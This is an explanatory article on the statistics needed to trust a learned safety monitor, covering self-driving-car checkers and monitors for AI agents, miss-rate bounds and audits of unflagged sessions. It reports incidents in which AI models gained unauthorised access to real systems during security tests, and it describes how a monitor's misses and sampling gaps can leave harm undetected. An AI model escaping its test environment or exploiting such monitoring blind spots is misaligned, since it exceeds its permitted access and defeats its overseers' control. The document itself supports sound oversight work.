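# How much operating history a learned monitor needs before its reliability can be trusted

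## What a learned monitor is and what its operating history records

A learned monitor is a trained model that watches another system and raises an alarm, or steps in, when it judges that the system is doing something harmful. The monitored system may be the software in a self-driving car, or an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. Engineers can work out what a conventional protection system, of the kind fitted to dangerous machinery long before machine learning, will do by studying its design. A learned monitor gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can yet tell from its millions of parameters which dangers it will miss. Much of the case for trusting one therefore has to come from its operating history, which is the record of the cases a given version has judged in real use, with whatever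 its owner knows of the right answers.

### Two monitors at work

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a self-driving car with two software channels running side by side. The driving channel uses data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and maps to identify what is on the road, predict where it will go next and propose a manoeuvre. The checking channel contains the monitor, which receives the proposal along with the state of the car and the surrounding traffic, and returns a verdict of allow or intervene. If the verdict is intervene, the car drops the proposal and can switch to a fallback channel designed to minimise risk.

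In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a monitor for AI agents. On July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking security tests with their usual safeguards off, and an outside test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then built a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes, to detect when an agent probes its test environment aggressively, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. When it flags an attempt, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

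Neither monitor would be necessary if its owner could trust the monitored system. Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that containment matters but does not replace monitoring, because whoever builds it has to predict the failures in advance. Some security tests also need a live internet connection, which rules out the most obvious form of containment, cutting the system off from the internet.

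### Simple guards and guards that need machine learning

Classical safety engineering requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, which machine learning does not allow. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with "guards", components that check its behaviour during operation and can override it. With a good guard, a system may be safe enough even if its learned part performs poorly.

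Whether a guard can be built from conventional, well-understood parts depends on what it has to perceive. An unmanned aircraft under AI control may count as safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems, which engineers can understand thoroughly, can check its position and turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded. Guarding a self-driving car is harder, because the guard needs to know where the other cars and the pedestrians are to check whether a lane change is safe, and finding that out generally takes machine learning. They call this kind of system unassuredly guarded. If the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same data will treat the road as clear and approve the manoeuvre, even if its own calculations are correct.

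Engineers can avoid machine learning by using a cruder guard, such as automatic emergency braking, but it covers only part of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. Passengers may also object to a car whose only response to trouble is to brake hard.

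They then compare eight arrangements, from an AI system with no guard to one with several layers. A conventionally written guard that shares the AI's picture of the road inherits every error in that picture, so an assessor still cannot vouch for the whole system. Giving the guard its own perception system adds little by itself, because the guard's picture may be the faulty one. Merging the output of two differently built perception systems into one picture provides what they call weak assurance. For strong assurance, they want a simple, conventionally engineered backup behind everything else. Nuclear plants have long worked this way: a control system runs the plant, a limitation system pulls it back when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system backs up both. The most elaborate arrangement has a set of simple backups, each suited to a narrow driving situation, and a detector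 that picks the right one.

A learned monitor belongs in the middle of such a ladder, where its job is to make the backup's blunt interventions rare enough to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the monitor's failure rate by the driving software's, since some situations are hard to interpret and may defeat both at once. If each fails once in 10,000 cases, multiplication gives one joint failure in 100 million, but joint failures may be more common than that.

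Agent monitoring divides the same way. A rule that blocks all network traffic, like the fence around the aircraft's airspace, is easy to understand and works if someone has switched it on. Deciding whether a long series of commands amounts to sabotage requires reading the commands and understanding their purpose, which no simple program does. So the owner installs a second trained model, and the doubt about the first applies to it too.

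### Cases, misses and false alarms

A case is one occasion on which the monitor must give a judgement. Reliability researchers call this a demand. For the car, Salako and Muhammad count each call to the monitor as one case, not each camera frame or laser reading that feeds it. For an agent monitor, the owner has to choose whether a case is a single command or a whole session, which determines whether a session of 200 commands counts as 200 cases or 1.

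A harmful case is one in which the monitor should raise an alarm. A miss is a harmful case in which it raises none, and a false alarm is an alarm in a case that was not harmful. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor misses, and the catch rate is the share it catches, so the two add up to one.

Much of the reliability literature uses a different number, the failure probability per case, which is the chance that the monitor misjudges a case, harmful or not. This number can differ greatly from the miss rate. Salako and Muhammad give an example of a log with 50,000 cases, in which the monitor made 2 false alarms and 2 misses. That is an error rate of 0.008%, but the miss rate could be almost anything, because the 49,996 correct verdicts include both harmful cases the monitor caught and harmless cases it passed. The miss rate would be 0.1% if the log contained 2,000 harmful cases,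 and 50% if it contained four.

Both numbers also depend on the operational profile, the mix and frequency of the cases that the monitor meets in use. A monitor that does well on dry streets by day may do badly in rain at night, so its overall miss rate can change with the weather even if the software doesn't. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their record to version 5.2 of the software, driving on dry city streets in daylight, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, applies the same restriction to any claim of trustworthiness, which holds only for a particular configuration, mix of tasks and environment, and for the evidence behind it.

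### What a log can hold

A full log records the monitor's version, its input, the conditions at the time, its verdict and the right answer for each case. The rows below come from a log excerpt that Salako and Muhammad invented. Conditions A are the driving conditions just described, and conditions B differ only in the range of speeds.

| Case | Conditions | Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Verdict | Right answer | Result |
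|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | A | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | allow | allow | correct |
| 418 | B | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | intervene | intervene | caught |
| 419 | A | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | intervene | intervene | caught |
| 420 | A | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | intervene | allow | false alarm |
| 421 | A | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | allow | allow | correct |
| 422 | A | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | allow | intervene | miss |

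Case 422 matters most for safety. Without the column of right answers it looks just like case 421, which is the main reason misses are hard to find. If all six cases concern the same object, the car closed 3.7 metres on it at a little over 7 metres per second, so the whole excerpt covers about half a second. Six cases so close together are much weaker evidence than six separate encounters, and Salako and Muhammad accept that treating successive cases as independent is at best an approximation.

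Analysts fill in the right answer differently depending on whether the monitor intervened. When the monitor allows a manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, they can check the recording to see whether the car broke a safety condition that they fixed beforehand. When the monitor intervenes, the recording can't show what would have happened otherwise. A car that brakes and stops safely, for example, may never have needed to brake. Analysts then have to reconstruct the alternative outcome from the earlier data, and their answer is only as good as the model they use. The same problem arises when a monitor blocks an agent's command before it runs, because any harm the command would have caused never occurs.

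The owner also can't simply enter a reviewer's opinion in that column. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed its automated monitors' flags on defective training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. To measure reliability, an audit has to establish the right answer independently of the monitor and include cases where the monitor raised no alarm.

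Full logs are expensive to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, and conclude that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical. They propose a common format that records which model ran, which tools it used and what data it read, with closer monitoring where the stakes are higher. Owners also save money by examining only part of the activity. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The monitored share is the part of the activity that the monitor examined. Harm in a session outside that share never counts as a miss, because the monitor didn't judge that session, so a monitor can have a very low miss rate while much harm goes undetected.

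Some even coarser logs record that a verdict was wrong but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### The claim and the confidence in it

A reliability claim, such as the claim that a monitor's miss rate is at most 1%, is about the monitor and its operational profile. Whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone knows. How confident the monitor's owner can be in the claim is a separate number. In Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, an assessor must be at least 95% confident that the failure probability per case is below a stated bound, where confidence means the probability the assessor assigns to the claim after seeing the record.

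The miss rate and the confidence in a claim about it are both percentages, and they are easy to confuse. Further operation changes the confidence but not the miss rate. A monitor that has met ten harmful cases and caught all ten has a perfect record, but a monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would produce the same record about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Ten cases can therefore support fair confidence that the miss rate is below a high bound, but very little confidence that it is below a low one. A short formula gives the number of harmful cases needed to support a low bound with fair confidence.

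### A million sessions a month

Suppose a company's monitor reads 1,000,000 agent sessions a month, and each session counts as one case. About 100 of the sessions are harmful, and the monitor flags 1,000. At most 100 of those flags can be right, so staff who open flagged sessions will find nothing wrong at least nine times in ten.

The failure probability per case is nearly useless here. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful and a monitor flags 1,000. If it caught every harmful session, it would be wrong 900 times, or 0.09%. If it caught none of them, it would be wrong 1,100 times, or 0.11%. A disconnected monitor, which flags nothing, would be wrong only 100 times, or 0.01%, the lowest rate of the three.

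They differ in their miss rate. At 1%, the monitor misses an average of one harmful session a month; at 10%, it misses ten. A real owner would not know that there were 100 harmful sessions either. The owner sees only the 1,000 flags and 999,000 unflagged sessions that nobody has opened.

The miss rate the company can accept depends on how it will use the monitor. A rate of 10% might do if the company only wants to reduce the number of sessions that staff read, and a sealed test environment is still in place to contain whatever the monitor misses. If the company wants to let agents work overnight on customers' data with nobody watching, even a 1% miss rate means about one undetected harmful session every month. After how many months of operation can the owner rely on this monitor, and for which of these uses?

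## How many cases a reliability claim needs

Suppose the company's monitor has caught every harmful session so far. Dividing misses by harmful cases gives a miss rate of zero, which is too optimistic whether there have been ten harmful cases or a thousand. For a system that has never failed, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recommends giving an upper bound on the failure rate, along with a confidence level. How low that upper bound can be depends on the number of cases.

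The simplest calculation assumes that the owner knows of every miss, that the monitor and its operational profile stay the same, and that the results of different cases are independent. Real records break all of these assumptions, and undiscovered misses are the most serious problem. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, defends such calculations anyway. It argues that checking a claim under the best possible conditions shows how overoptimistic the claim is, and that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

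### A record without a miss

If the miss rate is p, the monitor catches a single harmful case with probability 1 − p, and n harmful cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful cases would catch 59 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. An owner who has seen the monitor catch 59 harmful cases and miss none can therefore reject a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

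To find the number of cases for any other miss rate, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

ln is the natural logarithm, and the owner rounds n up to a whole number. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n harmful cases without a miss support a bound of about 3/n on the miss rate.

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed, no miss | Shortcut 3/p | Months at 100 harmful cases a month | Harmful cases needed, one miss allowed |
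|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 0.6 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 3 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 30 | about 4,740 |

The company would need eighteen days of perfect operation to support the 5% claim, three months for the 1% claim, and two and a half years for the 0.1% claim.

The other 999,900 sessions a month don't shorten the wait, because a monitor can't miss harm in a session that contains none. A safer system produces fewer harmful sessions, so its monitor needs more time to build a record. If only ten sessions a month were harmful, the 1% claim would take 30 months instead of three.

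The last column uses a formula from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2016 on testing self-driving cars. It adds the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

Allowing one miss raises the number of cases needed by almost 60%. The owner has to choose the column before counting starts, because switching from the no-miss column after the first miss lowers the confidence in the result below 95%.

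Owners also need fewer cases if they accept less confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are common standards, but the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. Claiming a miss rate below 1% takes 69 cases with no misses at 50% confidence, 299 at 95% and 459 at 99%, so a bound is almost meaningless unless its confidence level is stated.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two notions of confidence. In the classical sense, which the formula above uses, 95% confidence means that a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the miss rate were above the bound. In the other sense, confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the record. To calculate that probability, assessors need Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a set of probabilities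 for the possible miss rates before any case comes in, and revises them as the record grows.

The two notions give almost the same answer under the simplest prior, a uniform one, which treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start. After n clean cases, the probability that the miss rate is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1), so the 1% claim needs 298 cases instead of 299. Zhao and colleagues found the same difference for cars, where the two results differ by one mile out of hundreds of millions. An owner with good evidence from before deployment can justify a more favourable prior and may need fewer cases.

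### When the record contains misses

Most records contain misses. Suppose an audit finds that a monitor missed 10 of 100 harmful cases. The best estimate of its miss rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to about 18%, so the true rate could be half the estimate or nearly twice it. The interval has these limits because a monitor with a true miss rate of 4.9% would miss ten or more cases in 100 only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 17.6% would miss ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

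Spreadsheets often use a quicker method that calculates a symmetrical interval from the normal distribution. Here it gives 4% to 16%, which understates the highest plausible miss rate. With no misses, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Kalra and Paddock use this approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures, and point to exact methods for smaller numbers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several well-known estimates of the mileage needed to validate self-driving cars because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes.

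Measuring a miss rate takes far more cases than showing that it is below a bound. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate to within a fraction d of its value, with 95% confidence, requires about (1.96/d)² failures, or 96 failures for an estimate within 20%. A monitor with a miss rate of 1% would need about 9,600 harmful cases to produce 96 misses, and the company would take eight years to collect that many. Three months without a miss could show that the rate is below 1%. Most reliability claims are bounds because owners will not wait eight years to find out whether the rate is 0.8% or 1.2%.

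### Why history alone cannot support extreme claims

Some safety requirements are far stricter than a miss rate of 0.1%. Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a reason for such a strict limit. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many systems whose failure would be catastrophic. They also ask what a long period without failures can contribute to a claim that a system meets this limit.

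Their answer is that it supports a prediction about a future roughly as long as the past. For a monitor, the argument starts with the uniform prior. Averaged over all possible miss rates, the chance of k clean cases in a row is 1/(k + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m clean cases by the chance of n gives the probability that m more cases will be clean once n have been:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, the chance of repeating the clean record is just over one half, however long the record is. Littlewood and Strigini derived their version for continuous running time, with a slightly different way of expressing ignorance. They found that after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is exactly one half.

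After its monitor has caught 299 harmful cases without a miss, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. The same record gives only a 50% chance of no misses over the next three months, a 75% chance over the next month, and a 95% chance over the next 15 harmful cases, which span less than five days. These figures are consistent with the 1% bound because even a monitor with a miss rate of 0.3% would miss at least one of 100 harmful cases about a quarter of the time.

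The uniform prior arguably assumes more ignorance than anyone has, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that the details are open to dispute. But a different way of expressing ignorance doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An assessor with no other knowledge who needs an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby put that at around 115,000 years, and 1,000 copies running side by side would still take more than a century.

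Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reaches the same conclusion without using a prior. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would shorten the wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little for a reliable estimate.

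Butler and Finelli found one possible exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can process each one quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover the equivalent of all those years in 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight control systems receive ten or more inputs a second. An agent monitor is much closer to this exception. Its owner may wait a month for 100 real harmful sessions, but could write or collect thousands of others and run the monitor on them overnight.

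In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each answer was right. With a monitor, the invented harmful sessions may also not resemble the ones it will meet. A large test can show that a monitor is bad, or give its owner some confidence before deployment, but it can't replace operating history.

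The lowest failure probability an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the owner can do. In the same paper, Littlewood and Strigini reject a common reading of their work, that it sets a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. With 100 harmful cases a month, it is feasible to demonstrate a miss rate below 1%. Demonstrating a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million harmful cases, or 2,500 years at that rate.

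### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a case. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. One hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

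A million miles without a death is weak evidence that a car is safe. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, asks how anyone could tell from such a record whether a car kills once in 100 million miles or once in 10 million. The safer car would produce that record 99% of the time, and the more dangerous one 90% of the time. Injuries and minor crashes are much easier to study because they happen far more often. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim that a car does at least as well.

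Waymo, the robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has now driven almost the whole distance. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The record includes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

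That death counts if the claim covers every death in a crash involving the car, as the human figure does. With one death allowed, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 435 million miles. If the claim covers only deaths that the driving software caused, this one might not count, but then the human figure is no longer a fair comparison. Clubic adds that Waymo's miles are all on city streets and are still too few to analyse fatal crashes separately.

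Dividing a record by location leaves even weaker evidence for each place. Waymo estimates that a typical human driver covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A driver with that average would have none about 30% of the time, so even a record with no such crashes in Atlanta would be weak evidence that Waymo has fewer of them. A monitor's record is also weaker when its owner wants a separate miss rate for each kind of harm. If five of the company's 100 harmful sessions a month involve stolen passwords, showing a miss rate below 1% for that kind takes five years.

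### Hours "proven in use"

Some safety standards base requirements on this arithmetic. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a manufacturer to reuse an unchanged component based on its service record, under what it calls a "proven in use" argument. For components guarding against the most severe hazards, the target is less than one incident in a billion hours, and the standard requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident. For the least severe of its four classes, the target is less than one incident in 10 million hours, and the requirement is 12 million hours.

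In both classes the required record is 1.2 times the target interval, rather than the three times given by the shortcut for 95% confidence, because ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence. Since ln(0.3) is about −1.2, the formula gives the standard's hours. At 95% confidence, the most severe class would need 3 billion hours. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 1.2 billion hours in a little over three years, which is feasible for a mass-produced part but not for a prototype.

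Other standards are less optimistic about complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

A monitor's misses should also be counted per case of misbehavior rather than per hour, because it can miss only when there is something to catch. A billion hours of watching a system that never misbehaved would provide no evidence about the monitor's miss rate. False alarms can sensibly be counted per hour, since they can happen at any moment. Littlewood and Strigini draw a similar distinction between two kinds of system. They use a failure rate over time for systems that continuously control something dangerous. For a system that acts only when another one gets into trouble, such as the emergency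 shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they use the probability of failure each time it has to act.

### Starting the count again after each miss

An owner with enough cases can still count them wrongly. Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is 8%, and its owner wants to claim a rate below 5% and knows that this takes 59 clean cases. Whenever the monitor misses a case, the owner resets the count to zero and waits for a clean run.

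The run will come eventually. A monitor like this catches 59 in a row only 0.7% of the time, but the owner keeps giving it new chances. If q is the catch rate, the average wait for a run of length n is

(1/q^n − 1) / (1 − q)

A monitor that catches 92% of harmful cases needs about 1,700 of them, on average, to reach a run of 59 catches in a row, which would take the company 17 months. By then it has missed about 136 cases. Its owner, relying on the run alone, would claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of harmful cases, when the true rate is 8%.

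Over all 1,700 cases, the monitor missed 136, a miss rate of 8% with a 95% interval from about 7% to 9%. The formula for a clean record applies to the first n cases, or to any n cases chosen before anyone has seen the results, but not to the best stretch in a long log.

An owner who repairs the monitor after each miss has a better reason to start again, because the old record belongs to an earlier version. But if the repairs do nothing, the same monitor with an 8% miss rate still gets new chances until it has a lucky run. The owner should therefore publish the records of the abandoned versions as well as the successful one.

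### Checking the record every month

Owners can make a milder version of the same mistake without meaning to. Suppose an owner plans for 59 clean cases but sees one miss. The table allows one miss in 93 cases, so the owner extends the trial to 93. A monitor with a miss rate of exactly 5% has a 4.85% chance of passing at 59 cases and a further 2.63% chance of passing at 93. Its total chance of passing is therefore about 7.5%, too high for the owner to claim 95% confidence. Each further extension adds to that chance, and if the owner could keep extending the trial forever, this monitor would be certain to pass eventually.

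Staff need to know about a live monitor's misses as they happen, so it is unrealistic and perhaps irresponsible for the owner to fix the number of cases in advance and ignore the results until then. A better remedy is the confidence sequence, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after every case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the owner can check it daily and stop at any time.

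In betting terms, a bettor starts with one dollar and makes a series of bets against the hypothesis that the monitor misses 5% of harmful cases. Each catch multiplies the bettor's money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each miss multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The bettor breaks even on average if the miss rate is 5% and loses money on average if it is higher.

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that someone who makes fair bets in such a game and never goes into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. If the bettor does reach twenty dollars, the owner can therefore reject a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, no matter how often anyone looked at the results.

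With these bets, the money reaches twenty dollars after 73 harmful cases instead of 59 if the monitor misses none, and after 113 instead of 93 if it misses one. The owner therefore needs roughly a fifth more cases to be free to look at any time. The 0.99 and 0.01 in the bets reflect a guess that the true miss rate is about 1%. A poor guess makes the money grow more slowly, but it doesn't invalidate the conclusion.

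To turn this into a confidence sequence, the owner runs a similar game against every possible miss rate at once. After each case, the owner discards every rate against which a bettor has reached twenty dollars, and the remaining rates form the current interval. With this method, a monitor that misses 8% of cases has at most a 5% chance of ever passing as one that misses fewer than 5%. When the owner restarted the count after each miss, the same monitor was certain to pass eventually.

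### Cases that come in clusters

The last way to overcount is to treat related cases as separate evidence. Suppose one faulty tool leads agents to delete the wrong files in 30 sessions. Because the sessions are so similar, a monitor will probably catch most of them or miss most of them. Catching all 30 is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than catching 30 unrelated cases of harm.

Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with a number called the design effect:

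design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of cases in each cluster, and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If r is 0, results in the same cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters. If r is 1, the monitor catches either every case in a cluster or none. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

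Take 300 harmful cases without a miss, in ten clusters of 30, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the 300 cases count as about 19. Treated as independent, they would support a miss rate below 1%. As 19 cases they support only a bound of about 14%. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation within clusters | 300 cases count as | Bound at 95% confidence |
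|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

To support the 1% claim at a correlation of 0.5, the company would need about 4,600 harmful cases in clusters of this size, which would take nearly four years to collect instead of three months. More cases from the same ten clusters would barely help, because at this correlation ten clusters count as at most 20 independent cases, even with thousands of sessions in each. The company needs harmful cases of new kinds, from other tools, customers and tasks.

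The design effect also matters when deciding whether to count commands or sessions as cases. A session of 200 commands with a correlation of 0.5 between them provides about as much evidence as two independent cases, so an owner who counts each command separately overstates the evidence about a hundredfold.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. Bishop and colleagues accept that successive trips or miles aren't independent, but consider treating them as independent a tolerable approximation if accidents are rare. Zhao and colleagues also call this acceptable in many practical situations. That is plausible for a large fleet, where most fatal crashes are largely unrelated, but less so for an agent monitor, because thousands of copies of the same agent can run into the same fault on the same day.

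The owner can't estimate the correlation from a clean record. If the monitor has caught everything, the log doesn't show whether misses would come singly or in groups of 30. The owner has to estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as test cases the monitor missed or the record of an older version, or express the uncertainty about it as a prior. The correction is also approximate, because survey researchers devised it for averages and not for records without a single miss. When there is no evidence about the correlation, the cautious choice is to set it to 1 and count each cluster as a single case.

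## Finding the misses that the log does not show

The calculations so far assume that the company knows about every miss. In practice, its staff open only the sessions that the monitor flags. Suppose they open all 1,000 sessions flagged in one month and find that 90 were harmful. The log then contains 90 catches and no misses, which looks like a catch rate of 100%. The log would be the same if 5,000 sessions had been harmful and the monitor had missed 4,910 of them.

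### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test result influences which patients get the definitive check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented screening programme for 500 patients. The scans of 100 patients look abnormal, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of those 40 have the disease. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

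That figure is too high, because three quarters of the abnormal scans led to a biopsy and only a tenth of the normal ones did. The standard correction scales each group up to its full size. If two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found disease, about 67 of all 100 such patients have it. If one in eight did after a normal scan, 50 of those 400 patients have it too. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. For a monitor, the same correction is

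catch rate = (F × a) / (F × a + U × b)

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions, a is the harmful share of the flagged sessions that staff opened, and b is the harmful share of the unflagged ones they opened. The formula assumes that the opened sessions in each group are typical of that group. Random selection takes care of this. If reviewers pick whatever looks odd, b will probably come out too high, and if they pick short sessions that are easy to read, it may come out too low.

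The correction is also unstable when the checks find few misses. In the same example, finding one missed patient instead of two raises the corrected catch rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because its checks found no missed cases. One missed case would have cut the rate to 70%. In their simulations, a study of 5,000 patients that checked 10% of them was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100.

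Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### What a clean audit can show

Suppose the company now picks 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged sessions at random, opens them and finds nothing harmful. The correction again gives a catch rate of 100%. If the sample had contained one harmful session, it would have represented about 100 in the whole month, and the estimate would have been 47%.

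A bound is more useful than an estimate here. The formula for a record without a miss shows that 10,000 clean sessions rule out a harmful share above 0.03% with 95% confidence. That share of 999,000 sessions is about 299, so the monitor may have caught 90 harmful sessions out of as many as 389, or 23%.

The company may have been hoping for 90%, which would mean ten misses. An audit of 1% of the unflagged sessions would find none of those ten about nine times in ten, so the clean result was likely with a good monitor and quite possible with a bad one. To tell them apart, staff have to open a far larger share of the sessions. If they open a share f at random, the chance that they find none of M misses is (1 − f)^M. Setting this to 0.05 gives the size of audit needed:

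| Catch rate to show | Misses to rule out | Share to open | Unflagged sessions to open, all harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 50% | 90 or more | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| above 75% | 30 or more | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| above 90% | 10 or more | 26% | 259,000 |
| above 95% | 5 or more | 45% | 450,000 |
| above 99% | any | 95% | 949,000 |

At five minutes a session, the audit needed to support the 90% claim would take about 135 people working full-time for a month. It would also have to find no misses. Even if the monitor had only two misses, an audit of 259,000 sessions would find at least one of them 45% of the time, and the company would then have to review more sessions.

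The company can spread this work over time. If it audits 1% of unflagged sessions every month and never finds a miss, the bound on the total number of misses stays at about 299, while the number of catches grows by 90 a month. After 30 months it has 2,700 catches, enough to support a catch rate of 90%. By then it has audited about 300,000 sessions, and the result holds only if neither the monitor nor the operational profile has changed in that time.

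### Opening the suspicious sessions first

Most unflagged sessions are obviously harmless, and reading them is a poor use of staff time. Many learned monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so the sessions just below the threshold are a better place to look. The company can open more of these as long as it corrects for having done so:

estimated misses = sum of 1/π over all the misses found

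Here π is the chance that the audit would open that session. If that chance was one in two, a miss found there counts as two, because the audit probably passed over another like it.

Suppose the company opens 5,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and 5,000 of the other 989,000. It finds four misses among the high-scoring sessions and none elsewhere. Because it opened only half of the high-scoring sessions, it doubles the four misses to get an estimate of eight, which gives a catch rate of 92%. A random audit of the same size would probably have found no misses.

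The weighted audit gives a better estimate than the random audit, but it leaves room for more misses in the worst case. It found no misses in 5,000 low-scoring sessions, but there could still be about 590 among the other 989,000, twice as many as the random audit left room for in the whole month. If the monitor is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, sessions with that harm get low scores, and a weighted audit includes few of them. An interval calculated from the misses found does not reflect this risk, because a sample with no misses shows no variation.

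*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted audit that has run daily for over a year at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. The audit measures how many views go to content that breaks the rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from the models that enforce the rules, with a small constant added so that every item has some chance. In three policy areas, weighting by score found 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as weighting by views alone, for the same number of labels.

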